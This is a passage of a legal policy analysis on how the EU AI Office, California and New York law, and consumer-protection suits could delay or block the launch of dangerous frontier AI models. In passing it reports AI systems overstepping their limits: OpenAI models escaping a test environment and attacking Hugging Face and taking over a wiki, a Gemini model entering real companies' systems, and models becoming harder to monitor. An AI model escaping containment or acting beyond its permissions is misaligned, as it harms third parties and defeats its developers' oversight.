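If the provider of a systemic-risk model offers to mitigate the risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Christoph compares this with EU competition law, under which companies can settle a case by promising to change their behavior, without a finding that they broke the law. A binding commitment could be the quickest way to delay a release. For example, a company might promise to supply a new model only to a few hundred security firms until outside evaluators had tested it. It could also offer to limit internal use, which the Commission might have no power to demand.

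Such a promise is hard to enforce because Article 101's list of punishable conduct does not include breaking a binding commitment. The procedural rules let the Commission reopen a case if a company breaks its commitments, and the Commission could then fine the company for the original infringement. If there was no infringement, the Commission would have to request a measure under Article 93 and wait to see whether the company complied.

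If the dialogue fails, the company has a right to be heard. Article 94 gives providers the procedural rights in Article 18 of the EU's 2019 Market Surveillance Regulation, a law on unsafe and noncompliant goods. The authority must state its exact grounds, tell the company how to appeal, and give it at least ten working days to respond before the measure takes effect. If the matter is too urgent for that, the hearing comes afterwards.

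### The emergency route

The Commission's procedural rules of 20 July 2026 give it a much faster option, which is to order interim measures, "including preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available on the market". The Commission must show that the matter is urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the act protects. It must also make a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence at first sight shows a breach. It can issue the order before it opens proceedings that might lead to a fine. The rules have been in force since 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

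The power to order interim measures is the closest thing in any of the frontier AI laws to an emergency stop order for a launch, but it may not survive a legal challenge. It comes from the Commission's implementing regulation, and the AI Act's provisions on general-purpose models don't mention it. The Commission adopted that regulation under two articles that let it set detailed arrangements for evaluations and for proceedings on fines. Under EU law, an implementing regulation can fill in the details of a statute but can't add to it, and a power to block a product looks like an addition. By contrast, the Digital Services Act itself contains the power to order interim measures.

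The Commission's best precedent is *Camera Care*, a competition case from 1980. The regulation in force at the time didn't mention interim measures either, but the Court of Justice held that the Commission could order them, because otherwise its final decisions might come too late to be effective. The same reasoning applies when a developer is about to publish a model's weights.

Another weakness of an interim order is that Article 101 does not list refusing one as punishable, though it does list refusing a measure requested under Article 93. The Commission could close this gap by requesting the same measure under Article 93 on the same day, since the urgency would probably allow it to do so without hearing the company first.

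### The courts and the calendar

A company has two months and ten days to ask the EU's General Court to annul a binding measure. The measure stays in force unless the court's president suspends it. To get a suspension, the company must show that it has a plausible case, that it would suffer serious and irreparable harm before the judgment, and that its interests outweigh the public's. Lost sales rarely count as irreparable, because money can make up for them later. The company could argue that it would permanently lose customers to its rivals, but it would struggle to show that its interests outweigh the public's if the Commission had credible evidence of a risk of mass casualties.

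Two recent cases under other EU technology laws show how long a court challenge takes. Amazon asked for relief from parts of the Digital Services Act in July 2023. It won a suspension of one duty in late September and lost it on appeal in March 2024. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, challenged its designation under the Digital Markets Act in November 2023. In February 2024 the court refused to suspend the designation, and in July it dismissed the case, which had been fast-tracked. A frontier developer could therefore expect a ruling on suspension after about 12 weeks and a judgment after eight months at best.

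The act sets few deadlines for the steps before a request, so most of the durations below are rough estimates. The upper figure for the dialogue comes from the 105 days the Commission took to settle a Digital Services Act case with TikTok.

| Step | Legal minimum | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|
| Request documents and study the answers | None | 3 to 6 weeks |
| Get access to the model and evaluate it | None | 6 to 12 weeks |
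| Hold a structured dialogue | Optional | 0 to 15 weeks |
| Hear the company on the proposed measure | 10 working days | 2 to 4 weeks |
| **Total before an ordinary request** | | **11 to 37 weeks** |
| Order an interim measure instead | None stated | A few days to 3 weeks |

If the safety researcher in the earlier example alerted the AI Office on 2 July 2027, the ordinary route would end on 17 September at the earliest, three days before the launch. Any delay would force the Commission to skip the evaluation, use its emergency power or act against a model already on sale.

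If the company refused the request, fining it would take even longer. The company would have at least 21 days to respond to the Commission's preliminary findings and could ask for more time. Its outside lawyers and experts could also inspect the Commission's file.

### Models that are not yet on the market

OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. In September, Google disclosed that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a security test. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) found that experts disagree about whether the AI Office can use its powers in such cases.

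The narrow reading starts from the AI Act being "product legislation", as Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, described it to Soares. Under the definition in SpringLex's *Article 94 Procedural rights of economic operators of the general-purpose AI model*, a company becomes a model's provider only by placing it on the market, which means first supplying it commercially in the Union. Article 2 also excludes research, testing and development before that point. On this reading, a company with an unreleased model is not yet its provider, so the Commission has nobody to send a request to.

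The broad reading relies on the purpose of the systemic-risk duties. A duty to evaluate a model and reduce its risks would achieve little if it began only at launch, and under recital 114, providers should evaluate their models before placing them on the market. The Commission told Soares, as it had said in its guidelines, that the duties cover a model's whole lifecycle. That lifecycle includes later changes to the model, so a new version in testing may count as part of a model that Europeans already use.

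These arguments have different force depending on what the Commission wants to stop.

The power probably applies to a planned European launch. "Making available" includes the first supply of a model, so restricting it can naturally mean preventing a launch, and the Commission's procedural rules use the term this way. The exclusion in Article 2 covers testing but not the sale that follows. Even if a court held that the power covers only models already on the market, the Commission could prepare its request in advance and send it as soon as the model went on sale. That would be soon enough for a model kept on the company's own servers, but too late for one with downloadable weights.

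The Commission could not use clause (c) to stop a training run, because the clause covers supply and a company that is only training a model isn't supplying it to anyone. To order a pause, the Commission would have to describe it as a mitigation measure under clause (b), which would require evaluating the partly trained model first. Even if the guidelines are right that the duty to assess risks begins with pre-training, that duty does not imply that the Commission can halt the run. The AI Office would have a better chance of getting the company to offer a pause as a commitment.

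**Internal deployment.** Using a model inside the company isn't supply either, so clause (c) doesn't cover it. Recital 97 says the obligations should not apply to a company's own model used purely for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. But it adds that systemic-risk models should always be subject to the relevant obligations. If the second statement prevails, the Commission could use clause (b) to request safeguards on internal use. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, suggested to Soares that required measures might include restricting internet access until a company has fixed its safety problems.

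### What a withdrawal would achieve

An American company could comply with a withdrawal by blocking European customers. It could keep training the model, using it internally and selling it everywhere else. Some Europeans would get around the block with software that hides their location.

Europeans would also remain exposed to harms that don't depend on European sales. For example, the wiki that OpenAI's agents took over was from Graz, Austria (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The agents were OpenAI's own, so withdrawing its products from European customers would not have prevented the takeover.

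Pandit warned that a provider could also say it had shut down one model and was using another. The Commission would then have to decide whether the replacement was a new model or the old one renamed, and might have to evaluate it from the beginning.

A withdrawal would still hurt the company, since Europe is a large market and a public finding that a model is too dangerous to offer there would worry customers elsewhere. Withdrawal would work best against a company that has European offices and revenue and plans to stay. A company with no assets in the EU could leave the market and ignore any fine, because American courts generally don't collect penalties for foreign governments. The Commission would then have kept the model off the European market without affecting the company's decisions about training or internal use.

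If a model's weights are public, the company can remove its own download page and ask hosting sites to take down copies, but a recall would achieve almost nothing. Regulators would have to act before publication to have much effect.

### The first four months

By early December 2026, the Commission had used its new powers mainly to ask questions, and had not announced any request under Article 93 or any interim order against a model.

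Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv in August that the office did not send its first requests for information to every provider, because it was already in close contact with some. Its questions included how companies protect their models against theft by people or by AI. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) adds that the security questions also covered whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

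The Commission sharpened its tone in September, when researchers made the RubyGems incident public. Cornelißen quotes Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier as saying it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that the Commission could withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen considers it new for the Commission to publicly raise a recall in connection with specific incidents.

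In November, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic more questions, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It wanted to know how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Several civil society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, urged EU leaders to go further and use the full range of powers, from evaluating models to removing them from the market.

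The EU's access to models has improved. In the spring, the Commission met Anthropic several times but could not get access to its Mythos model, according to Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI nudifier apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026). By 10 September, the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Cornelißen reports. The threat of being forced to give access may have helped, although the summer's incidents also gave both companies a reason to cooperate.

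The procedural rules further strengthen the Commission's position on access. Under these rules, the Commission can ask for model weights and the same access that the company's employees have, and can require the company to turn off logs that would reveal what the evaluators did. A developer could still argue that these powers go beyond Article 92.

Few people are available to do this work. The evaluation unit had 36 staff in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Two months later, *The New York Times* counted about 40 people in the AI safety unit, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). If a thorough evaluation took ten people two months, a unit this size could handle three or four models at once, with almost nobody left for other work. The office can also draw on the Scientific Panel's 60 independent experts, and it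 has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing.

Political support is just as uncertain. *The New York Times* reported that Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and her colleagues had not decided whether to tighten regulation, given the possible economic and geopolitical harm. Brando Benifei, a lead negotiator of the AI Act in the European Parliament, told Soares that the office has enough legal power but needs political backing and resources to use it immediately.

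### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the AI Act, did not change Article 93. Parliament voted on the package on 16 June 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). It is best known for postponing the main rules for high-risk AI systems, which include systems for sensitive uses such as hiring. According to the WSGR Data Advisor, those rules now apply from December 2027, or from August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products.

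According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, the AI Office now enforces the act's transparency rules and prohibitions for AI systems whose provider also made the underlying model, and for systems inside very large online platforms and search engines. This gives the office another way to act against a chatbot, but on grounds such as hidden manipulation of users or failure to tell them they are talking to an AI. These rules don't cover the risk that the underlying model could escape its developer's control.

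Under the Commission's original proposal for the Omnibus, from November 2025, the Commission would also have organized tests of high-risk AI systems that the office supervises and that already needed an outside assessment before reaching the market. One example might be a system that identifies people by their faces. The tests would have checked each product against the high-risk rules. They would not have required a company to get permission for the underlying frontier model, and they would not have affected training or internal use.

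### Lessons from the Digital Services Act

The Commission's enforcement of the Digital Services Act offers some evidence of how it might use Article 93. It opened its first formal case under that Act, against X, in December 2023 and fined the company €120 million in December 2025. Developers release several generations of frontier models in two years, so if the Commission moved at a similar pace under the AI Act, it would punish releases long after they mattered.

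The Commission moved much faster against TikTok Lite, a version of the video app that paid users in France and Spain to watch and like videos. On 22 April 2024, the Commission opened a case because TikTok had launched the rewards without first assessing their risks, and announced it intended to suspend the rewards. TikTok suspended them itself two days later. In August, the Commission made TikTok's promise to permanently withdraw the rewards from the EU binding.

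The same sequence could work for a frontier model whose developer had skipped a required risk assessment. But a developer might resist more than TikTok, which gave up only a minor feature, because its main product could be at stake. The Commission also had a clear statutory basis for the interim measures it threatened against TikTok. And unlike the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, the Digital Services Act provides a route to a temporary court order blocking access to a service if the platform persists in a serious breach.

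The Commission can now use some of those stronger tools against one AI product, ChatGPT. It has designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, a category that the Digital Services Act regulates most strictly. Lena-Maria Böswald, a policy researcher whose analysis Uuk summarizes, considers the act the main framework for risks from ChatGPT's design and use, but says it does not regulate how developers build or train models. The Commission could use the act to have a dangerous ChatGPT feature suspended in Europe, but OpenAI could still use the underlying model internally and sell it to other businesses.

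## The release bans dropped from California's and New York's bills

California's legislature in 2024 and New York's in 2025 passed bills that would have prohibited releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of mass harm. Each bill let the state's Attorney General ask a court to enforce the ban. Governor Newsom vetoed California's bill in September 2024, and Governor Hochul signed New York's only after lawmakers agreed to replace its text. California's later law, SB 53, and New York's amended RAISE Act give neither state a power comparable to the EU's to keep a model off the market.

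### What SB 1047 required before training

California's bill, SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. It had no revenue threshold, so the venture-funded lab in the earlier example, with its $135 million training run, would have been subject to every requirement in the bill.

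Those duties began before training, when the developer had to secure the model against theft and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to describe how the company would test the model and when it would shut the model down, in terms objective enough for an outsider to check compliance. SB 53 doesn't hold frameworks to that standard.

The company also had to publish a redacted protocol and send it to the Attorney General, who could demand the full text. The company could start training without waiting for a reply. But California would have learned from a newcomer's protocol that a large training run was coming. Today the state may not hear of the model until launch.

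Before training, the developer also had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant promptly stopping the training run and every copy of the model it controlled. The blogger thezvi's *Guide to SB 1047* explains that the duty covered only those copies, so a company that had published its weights didn't have to retrieve them. No official could order a shutdown directly. Companies that rented out large computing clusters similarly had to be able to cut off customers who used enough computing power to train such a model.

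### The California ban and how a court would have enforced it

After training, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause a "critical harm". The main examples were mass casualties from a weapon of mass destruction, and mass casualties or $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. If there was an unreasonable risk of such a harm, the developer could not release the model, or use it internally except to train it, reasonably evaluate it or comply with the law. The ban would therefore have applied to a company that used an unreleased model to design its successor, even months before launch.

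The Attorney General could have sought civil penalties from a developer only if a violation had caused harm or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The injunction clause had no such condition, so the Attorney General could have asked a judge to block a release before it caused harm, or to stop a training run that began without a protocol.

Foley & Lardner (2024) described a July draft that expressly let courts order a full shutdown or the deletion of a model. The final bill instead allowed injunctions, declarations and any other relief a court thought appropriate. That wording was probably broad enough to allow a shutdown, but a judge would have had less explicit support for ordering one.

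California courts are fairly receptive to such requests. Under *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial*, a 1983 decision of the state's Supreme Court, if a government seeks an injunction authorized by statute and shows that it will probably win, the court presumes that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant. A developer could rebut this by showing that a delay would do it grave or irreparable harm, and the judge would then have to weigh the two harms.

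The Attorney General might still have learned of the danger too late. Developers had up to 30 days after a model's first release or substantial internal use to submit a signed statement about its risks. To bring a case earlier, the Attorney General would have had to rely on the protocol, a whistleblower or an incident report. SB 1047 had stronger rules than SB 53 on whistleblowers and incident reports. It protected contractors as well as employees, and it required a report within 72 hours if a model acted on its own in a way that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody was hurt. OpenAI would have had more trouble arguing that the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face fell outside that reporting rule than outside SB 53's.

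SB 1047 would also have created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models, with seats for the AI industry, the open-source community and experts on weapons, AI safety and cybersecurity. The board would have approved the state's regulations on compute thresholds and audits, and its guidance on preventing critical harms. A developer that met the bill's requirements could have trained and released a model without the board's approval.

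### New York's shorter ban

The version of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 barred large developers from deploying a model if doing so would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". The Attorney General could seek an injunction for a violation, again without waiting for harm. The bill's definition of "deploy" included using a model, except to develop or evaluate it, so the ban also covered internal deployment.

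The definition of critical harm would have made the ban hard to apply in some cases. It required at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. If a person misused the model, the harm counted only if the misuse was reasonably foreseeable as a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. It is hard to show before a launch that a terrorist attack is probable, even if the model would clearly make one easier. Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, notes that the final law dropped this language. Its definition is therefore broader, although the law gives New York less power to prevent the harm than the bill would have.

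The legislature had already removed annual audits and a duty that applied before training by the time of the final vote. An earlier New York State Senate print of the bill required a newcomer planning a sufficiently expensive training run to write a safety protocol and send it to the state's homeland security division before starting.

### From the signing memorandum to the amendment

AI companies and startups urged Hochul to bring the bill closer to California's SB 53, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). She went further than some of them wanted. Lapowsky, in *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*, reported that Hochul proposed replacing the bill's entire text with a minimally changed version of California's. Lapowsky observed that her version would require a company to publish its test results but would let it release a model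 that had failed the tests.

A super PAC funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was running an ad against Alex Bores, the bill's Assembly sponsor. One of Lapowsky's anonymous sources guessed that this had scared the governor. Her spokesperson said donations had no effect on her decisions, and Bores himself had recently raised $250,000 for her campaign at a fundraiser.

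In her memorandum on signing the bill, Hochul gave the legal reason that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", and wrote that she and the legislature had agreed on "certain clarifications" (quoted in Berman and Oberfield, 2025, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*). The amending bill, S. 8828 (New York State Senate, 2026), goes beyond clarification by replacing the entire article. The new article has no release ban or injunction clause, and its definition of "deploy" covers only making a model available to third parties.

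The original act was due to take effect on 19 March 2026, 90 days after Hochul signed it. On 27 March, she signed the amendment, which moved the date to 1 January 2027. On a literal reading, New York had a release ban in force for eight days.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE as passed in 2025 | RAISE as amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety measures due before training | Yes | No | No | No |
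| Ban on releasing a dangerous model | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Ban on dangerous internal use | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Injunction for the Attorney General | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Main safety duties apply to the example lab | Yes | No | Yes, once it has trained the model | No |

### The arguments over the bans

Hochul's complaint about specificity was partly justified. A judge would have made the final decision about which risks were unreasonable, so the Reason Foundation's *New York's RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* overstated the problem when it argued that the Attorney General would have extraordinary discretion to decide this. Courts also decide what is reasonable in ordinary negligence cases, but there judges can draw on long experience of car crashes and faulty machines, and nobody has comparable records for AI-assisted pandemics.

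The New York bill gave judges no criteria for applying its ban. California's SB 1047 listed factors for deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care, including how rigorously it had investigated the risks and how its protocol compared with those of similar developers. Hochul and the legislature could have added a similar list to New York's ban, but they deleted the ban instead.

Critics also worried about how SB 1047 would affect open models. The bill required a developer to consider the risk from modified copies of its model as well as from the original. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can try to train its safeguards away, so a developer would have found an open release harder to defend than access through its own servers. Supporters could reply that an open release is harder to undo. I think they had the stronger argument when a model can help build a weapon, but the ban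 might also have discouraged the release of safer models that researchers and small companies rely on.

The burden on small firms was mostly indirect. CalChamber, California's main business lobby, argued that SB 1047 would have stifled innovation, but the bill treated a company as a developer only if it spent more than $100 million on training, or more than $10 million on fine-tuning a covered model. In New York, a parents' letter published by the Tech Oversight Project (2025) likewise pointed out that RAISE covered only the very largest companies.

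In his veto message, Newsom (2024) warned that smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous as large ones, so a law about large models could give the public "a false sense of security". Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, complained that Newsom had criticized the bill for doing both too little and too much, according to TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill*.

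Newsom also wanted rules based on "empirical evidence and science", and on how people use a model rather than its size. This was a fair criticism of the duties before training, which depended on computing power and cost. It was a less fair criticism of the ban, because size only determined which companies had to check their models. A company could still release a very large model if the risk was reasonable.

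It is harder to decide what evidence should be enough to block a release. Newsom agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* reported that Wiener wanted to "get out ahead of it". The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio backed the bill. A state that insists on evidence from past disasters can't prevent the first one, but a state that accepts laboratory tests and expert forecasts will sometimes block a model that would have done no harm.

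Wrongly blocking a model is easier to undo than wrongly releasing one. A judge can lift a mistaken injunction after a few weeks, though the company may have lost customers by then, whereas nobody can recall published weights or reverse a mass poisoning. That is a good argument for a narrow ban with quick court review. The case for such a ban is also stronger now than in 2024, because the incidents of summer 2026 showed that models can escape their developers' control. Newsom's own administration has since proposed emergency shutdown powers.

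### What a court can still order

SB 53 took what a California State Assembly analysis called a "light-touch approach". Its enforcement section, reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, lets the Attorney General sue only for a civil penalty. Only employees who suffer retaliation can ask for an injunction under the act.

The Attorney General has a general power to sue to enforce California law, and might ask a judge to stop a launch that would breach the company's framework. The company would have a strong argument that lawmakers deliberately left this power out of SB 53, since they had put an injunction clause for the Attorney General in SB 1047 and gave employees one in SB 53. Even if the Attorney General won, the judge could only hold the company to its own framework, so a launch that the framework allowed could go ahead.

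New York's amended act also lets the Attorney General sue only for a civil penalty. Gluck's comparison chart lists injunctive and declaratory relief too, but those remedies are in the 2025 bill, not in section 1427 of S. 8828. Declaratory relief is a ruling on what the law requires, without an order to do anything. It would have been useful for settling a dispute over an ambiguous framework, such as the one over GPT-5.3-Codex in California, before a launch.

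Both acts leave other state laws in place, so an Attorney General who wants to block a release has to seek an injunction under those laws.

### Whether DFS could delay a launch by regulation

DWT describes DFS's rulemaking authority as broad, but the clause that lets the department's AI office implement the act and add reporting requirements doesn't mention approving, delaying or suspending a model.

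A rule prohibiting a launch until the office finished its review would probably fail in court. In *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), New York's highest court struck down a health agency's smoking restrictions because the agency had made policy choices that belonged to the legislature. In 2014, the court rejected New York City's limit on the size of sugary drinks for similar reasons. In these cases, the court considers, among other factors, whether lawmakers have tried and failed to agree on the subject. DFS would be in a worse position because lawmakers did agree on a release ban and then repealed it.

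A short waiting period has a better chance if DFS writes it as a reporting rule. The office could require large developers to send it their risk assessments 14 days before a launch, and call this an additional reporting requirement, which the act expressly allows. A developer would answer that the act lets it publish its transparency report on launch day, and that DFS can't remove that option. The office could reduce that risk by keeping the report's deadline and requiring only a separate notice of the planned launch date.

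A rule requiring two weeks' notice before a launch would give officials time to ask questions, but it wouldn't let them extend the wait. If a company launched a model without giving notice, New York's Department of Financial Services could not order the model withdrawn. The Attorney General could seek a penalty, but would first have to persuade a court that a notice required by regulation counts as a document required "under this article".

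DFS would also need the rule in place before it learned of a worrying model. New York agencies must normally allow at least 60 days for public comment. They can adopt an emergency rule immediately when public safety requires it, but an emergency doesn't give DFS any power it lacks under the act.

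## Consumer protection and unfair-practices law as a way to block a launch

An attorney general can use general laws against unfair and deceptive business practices to ask a court to stop a frontier model. Legislators wrote these laws mainly to address false advertising and dishonest sellers, but they worded them broadly, and several let a judge act before the unlawful conduct starts. In 2026, Florida, California and a group of nonprofits each asked a court to apply such laws to models that companies were still developing or testing.

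### Laws that cover future conduct

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive acts in commerce. Section 13(b) lets the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, ask a court for an injunction if it has reason to believe that a company "is violating, or is about to violate" a law the agency enforces (OpenJurist).

California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL) goes further. It covers any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business act or practice", according to the City of Larkspur's *Business and Professions Code*, so a single launch can qualify. A court can issue an injunction against anyone who "engages, has engaged, or proposes to engage" in such conduct, according to Justia's *2023 California Code* (2023). The Attorney General, some local prosecutors, and private plaintiffs who have lost money or property can sue. The state's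 false advertising law also allows injunctions against a company that "violates or proposes to violate" it, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 17535*.

In New York, section 349 of the General Business Law lets the Attorney General seek an injunction against a business that has engaged in deceptive acts or "is about to engage in" them. An amendment that took effect in February 2026 added unfair and abusive acts, which only the Attorney General can pursue. The Attorney General must normally give the company notice and five business days to respond before suing, but can skip this step in an urgent case if notice would be against the public interest.

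Once a company announces a launch date, it is clearly proposing to do whatever the launch involves, so the wording of these laws is rarely the main obstacle. It is harder to show that the launch would be unlawful.

### How close the violation must be

The launch date matters more if a company hasn't announced one. In *FTC v. Shire ViroPharma* (2019), the FTC accused the drug company of filing baseless petitions with the government to delay cheaper competitors. Skadden's *Third Circuit Holds FTC Must Show Defendants Are ‘About to Violate’* (2019) explains that the alleged misconduct had ended nearly five years before the FTC sued, and that Shire had since sold the drug. The FTC argued that Shire still had the ability and the incentive to do the same with other drugs.

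The appeals court for Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware upheld the dismissal of the case. It held that section 13(b) covers "existing or impending conduct" (quoted in Washington Legal Foundation, 2019), and that a past violation and a likelihood of recurrence are not enough. The judges did not define how imminent a violation must be, leaving the "exact confines" of the wording to be decided later, according to a Congressional Research Service analysis hosted by the Federation of American Scientists.

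Halm (2022) contrasts *Shire* with *FTC v. Evans Products*, a 1985 decision by the appeals court that covers California. Under *Evans*, a court can issue an injunction if violations are continuing or likely to recur. OpenAI and Anthropic are based in San Francisco, so the FTC could sue them under that rule, which is more favorable to the agency than the one in *Shire*.

Suppose a company has launched two models with false safety claims and is training a third, with no release date. Under *Shire*, a suit over the third would probably be premature. In California, the FTC could argue that the first two launches make a third violation likely. If the company then announced a release date and repeated the false claims, the FTC would have a good case both under *Shire* and in California.

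The FTC can also bring a case before its own administrative judges and obtain a cease-and-desist order, but this is of little use against a launch that is a week away. Epstein Becker Green's *Antitrust Byte* says the process "can take some time", which is why Congress added section 13(b).

### What the government would have to prove

Federal law treats a statement, omission or practice as deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company intended to mislead anyone or that anyone was harmed. California similarly treats a practice as "fraudulent" if it is likely to deceive members of the public.

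A practice can be unfair under section 5 even if it involves no false statement. It must cause or be likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

To get a preliminary injunction, which lasts while the case continues, the FTC must show that the order would be in the public interest. The judge considers how likely the agency is to win and weighs the interests on both sides. In *Starbucks v. McKinney* (2024), the Supreme Court required the federal labor board to meet the stricter test for ordinary plaintiffs, who must show that they are likely to suffer irreparable harm. A developer would argue that the FTC has to meet the same test. The FTC could answer that section 13(b), unlike the labor statute, sets out its own test.

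A California prosecutor may find it easier to get a preliminary injunction. Because the state's Unfair Competition Law (UCL) expressly authorizes injunctions, a prosecutor who first shows that the case will probably succeed could use the presumption from *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant.

### A suit filed a week before launch

The large developer in the earlier example plans to launch its model on Monday, 20 September 2027. Suppose the developer has promised in its safety framework not to release a model that can give expert-level help with a biological weapon unless outside testers confirm that the model's safeguards work. It tells customers on its website that the new model has met this standard. The safety researcher who contacted the California Attorney General in July has handed over records showing that no outside test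 took place and that the safeguards failed in 30 of 100 internal attempts.

The Attorney General sues in San Francisco on 13 September and asks for a temporary restraining order, a short-term emergency order that keeps things as they are until a fuller hearing. The filing includes the company's public claims, the internal results, a sworn statement from the researcher, and another from an independent biologist who explains what the failures mean.

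| Date in 2027 | Step in the California case |
|---|---|
| 13 September | The state sues and tells the company that it will ask for an emergency order |
| 14 September | A judge hears both sides and could block the launch |
| 20 September | The company misses its launch date if the judge granted the order |
| 29 September | Normal deadline for the hearing on a preliminary injunction |
| 6 October | Latest date for that hearing if the judge finds good cause to extend the deadline |
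| 2028 or later | Trial |

The first order could therefore delay the launch by nine to 16 days, and a preliminary injunction could delay it until trial. The company could appeal the injunction. In California, an appeal normally suspends an order to do something new, such as building a better monitoring system, but leaves an order not to do something in force. The state therefore has good reason to sue before the launch and ask for a simple prohibition.

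The federal courts can move just as quickly. On 12 June 2023, the FTC asked a judge in San Francisco to stop Microsoft from buying the game company Activision Blizzard. The court issued a temporary order the next day. Another judge heard five days of evidence and refused a preliminary injunction on 10 July, four weeks after the FTC filed. But the FTC had been pursuing an administrative case against the merger since December 2022. An agency that first heard of a dangerous model in early September would have far less evidence ready.

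The company's best delaying tactic might be to move the case from state to federal court, which it can try without the state judge's permission. Florida's suit against OpenAI shows how long this can take. The state sued in a county court on 1 June 2026 (PPC Land, *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*, 2026). By mid-July the case was before a federal judge, and Florida was trying to return it to state court (Breckenridge, *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon*, 2026). The judge had sent it back by mid-September, about 15 weeks after Florida sued (Dickerson, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*, 2026).

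A developer that did the same on the night of 13 September 2027 could move the case from state to federal court before the emergency hearing. The Attorney General would then have to ask a federal judge for the temporary order, and might get it, but a dispute over which court should hear the case could easily take the whole week.

### A misleading safety claim

The claim on the company's website is the easiest part of this case to prove. The company said the model had met a standard, but its own records show it had not. Many business customers would care whether a model helps people make weapons, so the claim is probably material.

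Deception law is limited by its remedy. A judge who finds a statement misleading can order the company to stop making it, but the company could then delete the claim, publish the test results and still launch within days. The law mainly protects a customer's ability to choose, such as by declining to buy a model that failed its tests, and the victims of a biological attack would not have that choice.

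Breaking its framework makes this harder for the company to fix, because its promise not to release the model is still public. The company would have to announce that it was abandoning the promise. That would be awkward to explain to customers a week before a launch, and it would come close to admitting a violation of SB 53.

Penalties under the UCL might matter more than SB 53's. The maximum is $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Reaching SB 53's $1 million would take 400 violations, but a court might count each customer who received the misleading claim as a separate violation. With a million such customers in California, the maximum would be $2.5 billion. At a 10% chance of paying that maximum, the expected penalty would equal the $250 million in profit that the developer in the earlier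 example lost from a three-month delay. A judge would probably set a much lower amount, but in 2022 a California appeals court upheld a penalty of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading statements about pelvic mesh implants, counting roughly 240,000 violations at $1,250 each.

### Turning an SB 53 breach into an injunction

The UCL's "unlawful" prong offers a more direct way to stop the launch. Under the California Supreme Court's decision in *Cel-Tech v. Los Angeles Cellular* (1999), the UCL makes violations of other laws grounds for a separate suit. SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its own framework. If launching the model would break that framework, the launch would be an unlawful business act that the company "proposes to engage" in, and a judge could forbid it.

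The company would reply that lawmakers deliberately chose not to let the Attorney General seek injunctions under SB 53, and that the state can't use a general statute to obtain that power.

The Attorney General probably has the better argument. In an earlier edition of the code on Justia, section 17202 of the UCL allows "specific or preventive relief" to enforce a penalty law in a case of unfair competition. *Cel-Tech* bars UCL claims where another law clearly permits the conduct or forbids the suit, but SB 53 doesn't permit a company to break its framework, and it preserves duties under other laws. In *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013), the same court allowed a UCL claim based on a federal banking law even though Congress had repealed that law's own right to sue. The legislature's silence in SB 53 is therefore unlikely to prevent a UCL claim.

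No court has yet ruled on the question for SB 53. Even if the state won, it could hold the company only to what it promised in its framework, and the company could weaken the relevant promise before the hearing.

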